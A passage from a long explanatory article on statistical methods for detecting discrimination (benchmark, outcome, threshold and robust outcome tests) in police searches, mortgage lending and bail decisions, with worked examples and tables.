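|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Adjusted for everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted for estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Adjusted for estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for risk widened the gap because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed: an estimated 2.7% were, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians. Adjusting for everything narrowed it because the forms listed reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but poorly predict whether someone has a weapon. The last row adjusts for location, in case police had good reasons to frisk more readily in some places. If they did not, this adjustment brings back some included-variable bias.

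A racial gap in frisk rates at equal risk doesn't prove that officers considered race. Jung and colleagues simulated stops in which race had no direct influence on the decision to frisk, and the risk-adjusted odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. The gap arose because the simulated officers relied on signs that predicted risk poorly. The method therefore suits a claim of disparate impact better than one of disparate treatment.

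In the third step, the researchers assumed that officers had noticed something not recorded on the forms, which could as much as triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even then, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians of equal risk. To check that tripling was a reasonable limit, the researchers deleted 20 variables about the circumstances of each stop from the simulated data. The range of estimates still included the true disparity.

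The single number θ can hide how a disparity changes with risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but the order was reversed at high risk. Which group fared worse therefore depends on how one averages over risk, and disparate-impact law has no rule for choosing the average.

The method also needs detailed records on each person, reliable outcomes for many of them, and a decision with one clear purpose. Frisks are unusually suitable because their purpose is to find weapons and the officer learns at once whether there was one. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) consider the method effective where it can be used but note that these requirements limit how widely it applies.

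Prices can also be compared at equal risk. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) found that Illinois insurers charged people in minority zip codes $34 to $158 more a year than people in white zip codes of comparable risk. It also found that the usual regression tests are badly suited to prices set by a formula. With corrected calculations, 16 of 34 insurers showed statistically significant and large signs of proxy discrimination, whereas standard practice would have flagged none.

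### Becker's outcome test

Gary Becker proposed a test that does not require the analyst to know what the decision maker saw. If a lender dislikes members of group A and holds them to a stricter standard, it will turn away some who are safer than the riskiest borrowers it accepts from group B. Its loans to A should then be repaid at a higher rate. Becker argued that without discrimination, borrowers from both groups should repay at the same rate, even if one group is less creditworthy overall.

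In policing, the outcome test works in the opposite direction because a search is a burden. If officers search one group on weaker evidence, a larger share of those searches will find nothing. Under the test, the lower hit rate for Hispanic people in the California stop data described earlier would be evidence that they faced a lower threshold.

This reasoning is sound for people at the margin, meaning those who only just qualified for a search or a loan. If officers search everyone with at least a 35% chance of carrying contraband, the hit rate among drivers right at the cut-off is 35%. But police records do not show which drivers those were, so the usual test averages over everyone searched. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, write this average as

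hit rate = E[r | r > t]

or the mean of the risk distribution above the threshold t. It rises if officers raise the threshold, but it also rises if more of the people they search are far above it.

### Infra-marginality

An example from Simoiu and colleagues shows how the outcome test can mislead. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can easily tell low-risk drivers from high-risk ones. They search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches of white drivers then find contraband 75% of the time, and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. The outcome test indicates a double standard against Black drivers, although officers applied the same threshold to every driver.

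This problem is called infra-marginality. The hit rates differ because of drivers far above the threshold, whom the officers would have searched under any reasonable standard. No driver in the example is near the 10% threshold, and the hit rates would be the same if it were 5% or 45%. They therefore contain almost no information about where the threshold is.

In the running example, the single-threshold rule flags 80% of A and 40% of B, so an unadjusted benchmark test suggests bias against A. The outcome test suggests bias against B, because the hit rate is 47.5% for B and 55% for A. Both results are wrong, since everyone faces the same threshold. The tests do no better on several of the other rules.

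| Rule | Share flagged, A / B | Hit rate, A / B | Benchmark test suggests bias | Outcome test suggests bias | Actual double standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-threshold rule | 80% / 40% | 55% / 47.5% | Against A | Against B | None |
| Equal-false-positive rule | 45% / 40% | 66.5% / 47.5% | Against A | Against B | Against B |
| Equal hit rates | 80% / 20% | 55% / 55% | Against A | No | Against A |
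| Equal shares flagged | 40% / 40% | 70% / 47.5% | No | Against B | Against B |
| Redlining bank | 90% / 20% | 49% / 49% | Against A | No | None on its own score, which ignores credit histories |

The first two rows show the same pair of results, but only the equal-false-positive rule has a double standard. An auditor with only these rates could not use the direction of the gaps to tell which rule was which.

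Both tests can be wrong even when they agree. Simoiu and colleagues describe two groups of drivers, red and blue. Officers search 71% of red drivers with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of blue drivers with a hit rate of 44%, so both tests suggest bias against red drivers. The tests would be right if these figures arose from thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. But if risk is more spread out among blue drivers, the same figures could arise from thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which would mean the bias is against blue drivers. Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test, which relies on the two tests agreeing, needs an assumption about the risk distributions to exclude such cases.

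False positive rates have the same weakness as evidence of a double standard. In the notation above,

false positive rate = E[(1 − r) × D] / E[1 − r]

where D is 1 for people at or above the threshold and 0 for everyone else. This too is an average over a group's risk distribution, which is why a single threshold produces unequal rates in A and B. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) extends the point to demands for equal accuracy: on the infra-marginal view, a model may fairly be less accurate for one group if its cases are harder to predict.

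### Who gets a mortgage

The best-known benchmark study is about mortgages in Boston. Federal law requires lenders to publish data on their applicants, and the data for 1990 showed that Boston lenders were nearly three times as likely to reject minority applicants as white applicants. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, debts and other things they considered. Four economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Alicia Munnell, Geoffrey Tootell, Lynn Browne and James McEneaney, therefore asked the lenders for the missing information on all Black and Hispanic applicants and a random sample of 3,300 white applicants.

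According to a summary by the Boston Fed (2020), the lenders were partly right. Minority applicants had less wealth and weaker credit histories on average, and adjusting for such differences reduced the gap in rejection rates from 18 percentage points to just over 8. Lenders rejected 28% of minority applicants and would have rejected 20% of white applicants with the same characteristics.

Critics argued that the economists had still omitted variables, used the wrong statistical model and had errors in their data. Two of the economists, Browne and Tootell, made many of the suggested changes in *Mortgage Lending in Boston? A Response to the Critics* and still found an effect of race. But Harrison (1998) concluded in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* that the data contained no significant evidence of discrimination when analyzed with valid methods. A later reanalysis in *What We Know About Mortgage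 Lending Discrimination in America*, from the federal housing department (HUD), found that the critics' objections could not explain the gap. The Boston result has survived considerable checking, though no such study can rule out every omitted variable.

Newer data show much smaller gaps. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, used confidential records from 2018 and 2019, when lenders rejected about 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. After adjusting for credit scores, debts and the recommendations of government underwriting software, they found a gap of 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants.

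Bhutta and colleagues also checked for omitted variables. The software does not consider race, yet it approved minority applicants less often than white applicants who looked identical in the researchers' data, so it must have used risk factors missing from those data. If these factors also explained the remaining gaps in lenders' decisions, the gaps should be largest at strict lenders, which give those factors the most weight. The gaps were largest at strict lenders and close to zero at the least strict ones.

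Included-variable bias is still possible in Bhutta and colleagues' study, because many lenders apply stricter standards than the software recommends and the regression treats those standards as legitimate. They acknowledge that these standards may not be fully justified when the government bears most of the default risk. The study is good evidence that disparate treatment in approvals is now much rarer than in 1990, but it can't show that lenders' standards have no disparate impact.

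### Who defaults

Tootell reported in 1993 that Becker and other critics thought the Boston economists had run the wrong test and wanted them to compare default rates instead. *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance* (Berkovec, Canner and colleagues, 1996) compared default rates for nearly 220,000 mortgages from 1987 to 1989 that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) had insured. Among the 1987 loans, 9.0% of Black borrowers and 4.3% of white borrowers had defaulted by early 1993. Adjusting for loan, borrower and neighbourhood characteristics left a gap of about 2 percentage points. If lenders had held Black applicants to a higher standard, Black borrowers should have defaulted less often, so the researchers concluded that the results were evidence against substantial bias.

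Berkovec and colleagues knew about infra-marginality, so they compared borrowers with similar recorded characteristics instead of using raw averages. Their argument depends on these borrowers also being similar, on average, in everything the lender saw but the researchers did not. The most important missing item was credit history. They estimated that leaving it out had inflated the effect of race by as much as 40%, which was not enough to change their conclusion.

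That estimate was probably too low. *New Evidence on the Relationship Between Race and Mortgage Default* (Cotterman 2002) added credit scores to a similar analysis of loans from the 1990s. The excess default rate among Black borrowers then shrank substantially, often to statistical insignificance, and in some versions reversed.

Leaving credit history out of the data biases the two tests in opposite directions, as Berkovec and colleagues pointed out. If minority applicants have worse credit histories on average, a study of rejections will exaggerate discrimination, because lenders rejected some applicants for credit problems the analyst cannot see. A study of defaults will understate discrimination, because those same problems make minority borrowers default more often. This may explain much of the conflict between the Boston and FHA results.

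Brueckner (1996), in *Default Rates and Mortgage Discrimination*, showed that the default study's result could occur with or without prejudice. A prejudiced lender accepts only Black applicants who are better risks than their records suggest, which lowers their default rate. If Black applicants have worse unrecorded characteristics on average, that raises the rate, and either effect can be larger. Quigley (1996), in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, concluded that the higher default rates were no evidence about discrimination. Berkovec and colleagues replied that loan performance should still be part of the evidence. That is reasonable if researchers have good credit data, but the data Berkovec and colleagues used were not good enough.

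Default rates would not settle the legal question. Ladd (1998), in *Evidence on Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, argues that the law is concerned with how lenders treat similar applicants, which the Boston study measured. Even a perfect outcome test would miss statistical discrimination, because a lender that uses race to predict risk accurately and applies one risk threshold to everyone has equally risky marginal borrowers in every group.

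### What borrowers pay

*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines mortgages backed by the FHA or by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies. The lender bears little of the default risk on these loans, so differences in risk do little to justify charging similar borrowers different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly higher interest than other borrowers of equivalent risk, costing them an estimated total of more than $450 million a year.

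Fintech lenders, which take applications online, did not eliminate the gap. Their disparities were similar to those of other lenders for mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller for FHA loans made from 2009 to 2015 and for FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. A lender that uses an algorithm and never meets the borrower can still charge some groups more, for example if it sets higher prices where people are less likely to shop around.

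Bartlett and colleagues also estimated gaps in rejection rates of 7 to 10 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues object that these estimates did not adjust for credit scores and other basic underwriting information. The objection is serious, because their own estimate, which did adjust for this information, was 1 to 2 points. Bhutta and colleagues also found no clear evidence that unexplained rejections were rarer at fintech lenders.

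The results on prices are harder to dismiss, but an interest rate is only part of the price. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called discount points, to get a lower rate. Hollier (2020), in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, reported that Federal Reserve economists found rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic borrowers, but that they also paid fewer points, which offset the difference. In the 2018 and 2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points in interest rates ($1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan) and $40 to $80 in upfront fees.

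### Two early repairs of the outcome test

In 2001, John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd tried to defend the outcome test with a model of how drivers and police respond to each other. Suppose a search is worthwhile if the chance of finding drugs is at least 35%, and officers notice that drivers of a certain kind carry drugs 70% of the time. Officers will search these drivers more often, and the drivers will respond by carrying drugs less often, until searching them is only just worthwhile. In equilibrium, everyone whom officers might search has a risk equal to the threshold. No infra-marginal drivers remain, so the hit rate equals the threshold.

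If the model is right, an analyst needs only hit rates. But the model assumes that drivers know how likely officers are to search people like them, and that both drivers and officers respond rationally. Simoiu and colleagues cite criticism that these assumptions are too strong, and Gaebler and Goel note criticism that they contradict the evidence. The New York data on pedestrians also fit the model poorly. The riskiest people officers stopped had about a 10% chance of carrying a weapon, several times the average, so risk had not settled at a single level.

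In 2006 Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang proposed a test that compares officers of different races. Officers of one race may be stricter than officers of another without being prejudiced, but they should then search every group of drivers more often and have a lower hit rate in each. If the ranking of officer groups by search rate or hit rate changes from one group of drivers to another, that is evidence of prejudice.

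Suppose two teams of officers patrol the same roads, and drivers have the risks in the running example. If the first team uses a 35% search threshold for both groups and the second uses 50%, the first team searches a larger share of both groups, 80% against 40% in A and 40% against 10% in B. If the first team instead uses 35% for A and 50% for B, while the second does the reverse, the first team still searches a larger share of A, 80% against 40%, but a smaller share of B, 10% against 40%. This reversal between groups shows that at least one team must have a double standard.

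The comparison is valid only if both teams meet similar drivers, which they don't if commanders send officers of different races to different neighbourhoods. It also detects only differences between the teams and does not show which is prejudiced. If both teams used thresholds of 35% for A and 50% for B, their search rates and hit rates would be identical, and the test would find nothing.

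## Estimating the search threshold from police records

Anwar and Fang's comparison cannot detect a double standard that all officers share. Detecting one requires estimating the search threshold, which police records do not contain. Simoiu and colleagues proposed the threshold test, which estimates the thresholds and risk distributions that could together have produced the search rates and hit rates in the records.

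### A model of one stop

The model breaks a traffic stop into three steps:

1. The officer takes in everything about the driver and arrives at a probability p that the driver is carrying contraband. The model treats p as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the driver's race and the officer's department.
2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the threshold that the department applies to drivers of that race.
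3. If the officer searches, contraband turns up with probability p.

The distribution in step 1 is a beta distribution, which covers quantities between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. Two numbers determine its shape. The mean, φ, is the share of stopped drivers who are carrying contraband. The other number, λ, is larger when drivers' risks are clustered more closely around the mean.

Omitted variables, such as a driver's evasiveness, are not a problem here because p already reflects whatever the officer noticed. They affect only the shape of p's distribution.

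Given φ, λ and t, one can calculate the search rate, which is the share of the distribution above t, and the hit rate, which is the average risk above t. The analyst knows only these two rates and has to infer the three parameters, but many combinations fit equally well. The red and blue drivers from the previous section show how much this matters. The table gives the rounded distributions behind the two scenarios.

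| | Red drivers, both scenarios | Blue drivers, first scenario | Blue drivers, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 35% | 39% | 34% |
| Standard deviation of risk | 9 points | 9 points | 18 points |
| Search threshold | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Search rate | 71% | 64% | 64% |
| Hit rate | 39% | 44% | 44% |

The police records would show only the last two rows, which are identical for blue drivers in both scenarios even though the double standards are opposite. More stops would not help distinguish the scenarios, because they would only make the estimates of the same two rates more precise.

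### Borrowing strength from other departments

Simoiu and colleagues get around this by analysing many departments at once. With four racial groups and 100 departments, the records give 800 rates, but a model with three separate numbers for every group in every department has 1,200 unknowns. They therefore assume that race and department make separate contributions to the risk distribution:

φ(r,d) = logit⁻¹(φ(r) + φ(d))

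λ(r,d) = exp(λ(r) + λ(d))

The first equation assumes that the difference in risk between drivers stopped in any two cities, measured in log-odds, is the same for every race. The second makes a similar assumption about the spread of the risks. The thresholds can still differ freely by race and department. This leaves 2 × (100 + 4 − 1) + 400 = 606 unknowns, fewer than the 800 rates.

Data from a single department would not be enough, since four racial groups would give eight rates and twelve unknowns. Two groups would not be enough either, because the unknowns would always outnumber the rates by two, however many departments were included. The model also pulls the estimates for groups that a department rarely stops towards the state average, so that a handful of searches can't produce an extreme threshold.

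### North Carolina

The data covered 9.5 million stops in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014. Simoiu and colleagues excluded the state patrol, which made 47% of the stops but only 12% of the searches. They kept the 100 largest local departments, leaving 4.5 million stops. Officers searched 4.1% of these drivers and found contraband in 29% of the searches.

| Driver's race | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred threshold (95% interval) |
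|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers differ by only three percentage points, but the inferred threshold for Black drivers is less than half that for white drivers. The hit rate alone would suggest a double standard for Asian drivers, but their inferred threshold is close to that for white drivers.

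In 57 of the 100 departments, both older tests suggested bias against Black drivers, because officers searched them more often than white drivers but found contraband less often when they did. The two tests gave conflicting results in 42 departments, and in one they both suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

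Simoiu and colleagues tested this result in several ways. They simulated officers whose thresholds varied randomly from stop to stop, with a standard deviation of up to five percentage points, and the gap remained. It also remained when they analysed each year, time of day, age group and sex separately. As a placebo test, they replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season, and found only small differences in thresholds, as expected.

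The choice of which searches to analyze matters more. Searches during arrests are routine, and North Carolina allows searches of people on probation on weaker evidence. If more Black and Hispanic drivers fall into these categories, their average threshold will be lower without any double standard. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only searches that officers justified by probable cause, the stricter legal standard, and excluded any that probation status might have prompted. The thresholds were then 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers.

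Thresholds should be higher for these searches, and the gap between white drivers and the other two groups remains. But the estimate for Hispanic drivers more than tripled, while the estimate for Black drivers hardly changed. The ordering of white and Black drivers is much better supported than any particular percentage, so I would not read the estimates as measurements of how much suspicion an officer needs.

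A lower estimated threshold for Black and Hispanic drivers could still have two explanations other than discrimination. The records do not show what officers suspected, and an officer might reasonably search on weaker evidence for cocaine than for marijuana. Departments may also search more readily in heavily policed neighbourhoods, where a search takes less time. If Black and Hispanic drivers are more often in either situation, the model will estimate a lower threshold for them even if officers apply the same standard to drivers of every race in that situation.

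### Raleigh

Raleigh's police searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. The hit rate was 16% for Black drivers and 13% for white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test instead suggests bias against Black drivers, with inferred thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers.

The disagreement comes from the upper end of the risk distributions. According to the model, the share of stopped drivers with more than a 20% chance of carrying contraband was four times as large among Black drivers as among white drivers. Searches of these high-risk drivers raise the hit rate, which is an example of infra-marginality.

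Simoiu and colleagues give three reasons to believe the threshold test here. First, all the tests find bias against Hispanic drivers in Raleigh. Second, bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research on traffic stops, though this is a weak argument, since a test is meant to show whether a particular department is an exception. The third and best reason is independent evidence about the risk distributions. Stops of Black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to end in a search because the officer had seen suspected contraband, and such searches succeed 52% of the time. Easy cases like these would produce a high hit rate even with a low threshold.

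### A faster version and a national study

Fitting the original model is slow, because a computer has to evaluate awkward beta-distribution formulas many thousands of times. Pierson and colleagues replaced the beta distribution with one built from a simple story. A share φ of people carry a weapon. The officer sees a signal that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for people without a weapon and on δ for people with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A larger δ makes the two kinds of people easier to tell apart. If x is the signal at which the probability of a weapon equals the threshold, and Q(x) is the share of a standard bell curve above x, then

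search rate = (1 − φ) Q(x) + φ Q(x − δ)

hit rate = φ Q(x − δ) / search rate

Computers evaluate these expressions quickly. On 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2012, the fitting time fell from nearly two hours to under a minute. Both versions found that police frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians on weaker evidence than white pedestrians.

The fast version of the threshold test made a national study practical. For *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2020), Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues compiled records of about 95 million stops by 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments. Eight of the state patrols and six of the cities had records detailed enough for the test.

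| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, state patrols | 32.0% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| Inferred threshold, state patrols | 20.9% | 16.0% | 13.9% |
| Hit rate, cities | 18.2% | 13.9% | 11.0% |
| Inferred threshold, cities | 10.0% | 5.0% | 4.6% |

The inferred thresholds fall in the same order as in North Carolina. After Colorado and Washington legalized recreational marijuana at the end of 2012, searches became much rarer for all three groups, but the inferred thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers stayed below those for white drivers.

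### How much depends on the model

Gaebler and Goel object that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine its estimates. This is a serious criticism, especially since Goel helped invent the test. A good fit to the observed rates does little to answer it, because both scenarios with the red and blue drivers fit their rates perfectly.

The New York analysis partly addresses this concern. The thresholds from the two versions had a correlation of 0.95, so replacing one family of curves with another made little difference. But both versions assume that race and location contribute separately to risk. If Black drivers' risks were unusually spread out in one city but not in others, for example, both versions could get the threshold there wrong in the same way.

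### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test, published in its final form in March 2025, is an alternative that needs no model of this kind. It combines the two oldest tests. If officers search one group more often than another and a smaller share of those searches finds contraband, the test indicates that the group faces a lower threshold. If they search the group more often and a larger share finds contraband, the test is inconclusive.

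The second scenario with the red and blue drivers shows that this rule can fail, so it needs an assumption about the risk distributions. Let f_A(r) and f_B(r) be the relative frequencies of risk r in groups A and B. The assumption, known as the monotone likelihood ratio property, is that f_A(r)/f_B(r) either never falls or never rises as r increases. This means that A's share of the people at each level of risk can't rise over one range of risk and fall over another.

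The theorem states that, under this assumption, if

Pr(D = 1 | A) > Pr(D = 1 | B) and Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) < Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

then t_A < t_B.

The proof uses two consequences of the assumption. For any cut-off, the group with the higher base rate has at least as large a share of its members above the cut-off as the other group does, and those members have at least as high an average risk as the other group's members above it. Suppose the theorem's conclusion is false, so that A's threshold is at least as high as B's.

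- If B has the higher base rate, then officers who used A's threshold for both groups would search B at least as often as A. B's actual threshold is the same or lower, which can only add searches. So A cannot have the higher search rate.
- If A has the higher base rate, then officers who used B's threshold for both groups would have at least as high a hit rate in A as in B. A's actual threshold is the same or higher, which can only raise its hit rate. So A cannot have the lower hit rate.

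Either way, one of the two observed gaps is impossible. The analyst need not know which group has the higher base rate, because one of the two simple tests must be right and they agree. A more general theorem in Gaebler and Goel's supplement covers officers who do not follow a strict cut-off, if their chance of searching rises with risk and they are about equally sensitive to risk in both groups. It also covers distributions with only a few levels of risk, like those in the running example.

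### When one group is easier to read

In the first scenario, the assumption holds and the test correctly identifies bias against red drivers. In the second, the assumption fails because blue drivers' risks are so spread out that blue drivers are overrepresented among both the safest and the riskiest people, and the test gives the wrong answer. The search and hit rates are the same in both scenarios, so an auditor who has only those rates can't tell which one applies.

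In Gaebler and Goel's lending counterexample, a bank applies the same standard to both groups, approving everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. The test would indicate discrimination against the second group, but the rates differ because the bank can more easily tell good risks from bad ones in that group.

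Such differences could easily arise in policing. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent people who expect discrimination may act nervously, which makes them harder to distinguish from guilty people, and that one group may have more practice at hiding contraband. The threshold test allows for this by estimating a separate spread for each race, but it has to make assumptions about the form of the distributions.

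Gaebler and Goel checked their assumption with estimated risks for applicants to an online lender, defendants with COMPAS scores, pedestrians stopped in New York and law students taking the bar exam. In each case, the minority share rose or fell fairly steadily from the lowest tenth of risk to the highest, with small exceptions. They then simulated decisions with these distributions and many combinations of thresholds. When the robust test indicated discrimination, it nearly always identified the direction correctly, whereas the ordinary outcome test often indicated bias against the group that decision makers had favoured.

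This is good evidence that modest violations do little damage. It is less conclusive about whether the assumption holds, because the researchers estimated risk without seeing everything the lender or officer saw, and the missing information could be more informative about one group than the other. The researchers also suggest asking whether the decision maker is ignoring useful information about one group, as redlining banks did, if the assumption fails badly.

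### California

Gaebler and Goel mainly analyzed 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. They kept agencies with at least 1,000 stops each of Black, Hispanic and white people. They excluded stops that officers made because of a known warrant, probation or parole, as well as consensual encounters and stops in schools.

The robust test indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test, by contrast, suggested that about a third of the agencies had a lower search threshold for white people than for Black people.

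Gaebler and Goel find the latter result implausible in light of earlier research. A better reason to distrust it is that white people probably had the lower base rate among those stopped. Under a single threshold, the group with the lower base rate usually has the lower hit rate, as group B does in the running example, so the ordinary test would tend to indicate bias against white people even where there was none.

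Chance could account for some of the 33 agencies. If an agency searches 100 people in a group and finds contraband on 25, the standard error of the hit rate is more than four percentage points. The supplement therefore recommends testing both gaps and reporting discrimination only if each is statistically significant. But with random noise alone, about a quarter of the agencies, or 14, would appear biased against Black people, and just as many would appear biased against white people. The actual results are far too lopsided to be the product of noise alone.

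Routine searches are a bigger concern. The exclusions apply to types of stop, not types of search, so searches made during arrests remain in the data. An agency that arrests a larger share of Black people will carry out more searches of them with little prospect of finding anything. Riesch and Raphael's statewide figures for 2023 show the same pattern for Hispanic people and have the same weakness.

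The test also does not show why the thresholds differ. Officers might apply the same standard to everyone within a neighbourhood but search more readily in neighbourhoods where many minority residents live. They might also sincerely overestimate one group's risk. Because Gaebler and Goel compare decisions with true risk, they count both cases as double standards. They note that such results can support claims of either disparate treatment or disparate impact.

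### The running example

Groups A and B satisfy the assumption because A's share of the people at each risk level rises with risk, from 25% at 10% risk to 57% at 40% and 80% at 70%. The last column of the table compares each rule's decisions with people's true risk, not with the score that the decision maker used.

| Rule | Share flagged, A / B | Hit rate, A / B | Robust outcome test | Double standard on true risk |
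|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-threshold rule | 80% / 40% | 55% / 47.5% | Inconclusive | None |
| Pooled-score rule | 100% / 40% | 46% / 47.5% | Against A | Against A |
| Equal-false-positive rule | 45.2% / 40% | 66.5% / 47.5% | Inconclusive | Against B |
| Redlining bank | 90% / 20% | 49% / 49% | Inconclusive | Against A |

The test flags the pooled-score rule and does not falsely flag the single-threshold rule, as both older tests did. However, the pooled-score rule's gap in hit rates is only 1.5 points, and its standard error in a real sample of this size would be about three points, so an auditor would need many more searches to be confident of the result.

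The test does not detect the equal-false-positive rule because group A has so many people at 70% risk that it still has both the higher share flagged and the higher hit rate. The test could detect the rule only if the decision maker flagged B more often than A. Even if the rule flagged nobody in A below 70% risk, it would flag 40% of each group. B's share would be higher only if the decision maker also began to flag people in B at 10% risk.

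Gaebler and Goel found the same limitation in their simulations. When groups' base rates differ widely, as they did for law students, the test detects only severe double standards. An inconclusive result is therefore not evidence that a police force treats groups alike.

The test doesn't flag the redlining bank because the bank's hit rates are exactly equal. One more unnecessary refusal in A would lower A's hit rate and produce the correct verdict, but no real auditor could measure a difference that small.

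### Who gets stopped

Both tests begin with people the police have already stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that police records omit people whom officers saw but chose not to investigate. If officers discriminate in that choice, estimates of discrimination from the records are biased. They show that many quantities of interest are then impossible to determine, even for the people in the records, without strong, untestable assumptions.

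In the running example, the robust outcome test can identify the wrong group as the target of discrimination. Suppose officers stop all 1,000 members of group A but only the 400 members of group B who already look suspicious, at 40% or 70% risk. They then search everyone they stopped whose risk is at least 35%. They search 80% of the people stopped in A, with a hit rate of 55%, and 100% of those stopped in B, with a hit rate of 47.5%. The test indicates discrimination against B. But officers applied the same search threshold to everyone, and the only people treated worse because of their group were the 200 members of A at 10% risk whom officers stopped for no good reason.

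The test fails because the stops have distorted the risk distributions. A's share of the people stopped is 100% at 10% risk, 57% at 40% and 80% at 70%, so it no longer moves in one direction as risk rises. Gaebler and Goel limit their claims to searches, partly because it is clear who was stopped but much less clear whom an officer might have stopped. The stopped population is well defined, but it may still violate the test's assumption.

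Discrimination in stops is a realistic possibility. The national study compared stops at the same time of evening in the weeks around the change to and from daylight saving time, when it is light on some dates and dark on others. Adjusted for time and place, the odds that a stopped driver was Black were about 3% to 4% lower after dark, when race is harder to see. The effect is small, but street lighting may have weakened it. In New York, Gaebler and Goel consider discriminatory stops the likely reason the white pedestrians in the records were more likely to be armed than the Black pedestrians.

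One response to Knox and colleagues was that the records can still support conclusions about later decisions if an assumption called subset ignorability holds. Roughly, the assumption is that among stopped people with the same recorded characteristics, race is unrelated to how officers would treat each person if they perceived that person as Black or as white. In reply, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* proves that this can hold only if the bias from selective stops exactly cancels the bias from omitted variables, a coincidence that would be hard to defend for any particular police force.

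The more promising approach is to study the stops themselves. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* derives upper and lower bounds on the effect of race, and finds that the traditional method can severely understate discrimination or miss it. Pierson and colleagues extended the threshold test to about 723,000 New York stops for suspected weapon possession. They had no records of the people officers let pass, so they used census figures for each precinct and assumed that officers were equally likely to encounter any resident.

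Residents are an imperfect stand-in for the people on the street, so the researchers varied the assumed white share of the population from half to twice the census figure. The inferred threshold for stopping someone stayed between 5.7% and 6.1% for white people, between 1.8% and 2.1% for Hispanic people and between 0.8% and 1.2% for Black people. The estimates barely moved because they depend mostly on the gap in hit rates, and the share of stops that turned up a weapon is the same whatever population is assumed.

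## Measuring the standard judges apply in bail decisions

Many courts assign bail hearings by rota, so which judge hears a case is close to random. Some judges release far more people than others, and researchers can use these differences to estimate how risky defendants at the edge of release are. Unlike the threshold test, this approach doesn't require modeling the whole risk distribution.

A marginal outcome test avoids the problem of infra-marginality by comparing only people at the threshold for detention. Under the single-threshold rule in the running example, the least risky people detained have a 40% risk in both groups, so the test correctly indicates no double standard even though the hit rates differ.

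Courts observe misconduct only among people they release, so in practice the test compares the riskiest people released in each group. If judges hold group A to a stricter standard than group B, the riskiest people they release from A will be less likely to commit misconduct than the riskiest people they release from B.

### Two judges and the same mix of defendants

Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each hear the cases of 1,000 members of A and 1,000 members of B, with the usual mix of risks. The strict judge releases only people at 10% risk, and the lenient judge also releases people at 40%. An analyst who cannot see anyone's risk can still find the edge:

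1. Count how many people each judge released in each group, and how many of them offended before trial.
2. Subtract the strict judge's figures from the lenient judge's.
3. Divide the extra offences by the extra releases.
4. Compare the result across groups.

This works because people in jail cannot offend in the community before trial, so the additional releases must account for all the additional offences. In the last column of the table, both judges apply a more lenient standard to B, with the strict judge releasing people with a risk of up to 40% and the lenient judge releasing everyone.

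| | Group A | Group B, same standard | Group B, more lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge: released (offended) | 200 (20) | 600 (60) | 900 (180) |
| Lenient judge: released (offended) | 600 (180) | 900 (180) | 1,000 (250) |
| Difference | 400 (160) | 300 (120) | 100 (70) |
| Offence rate at the edge | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Offence rate among everyone released | 25% | 16% | 23% |

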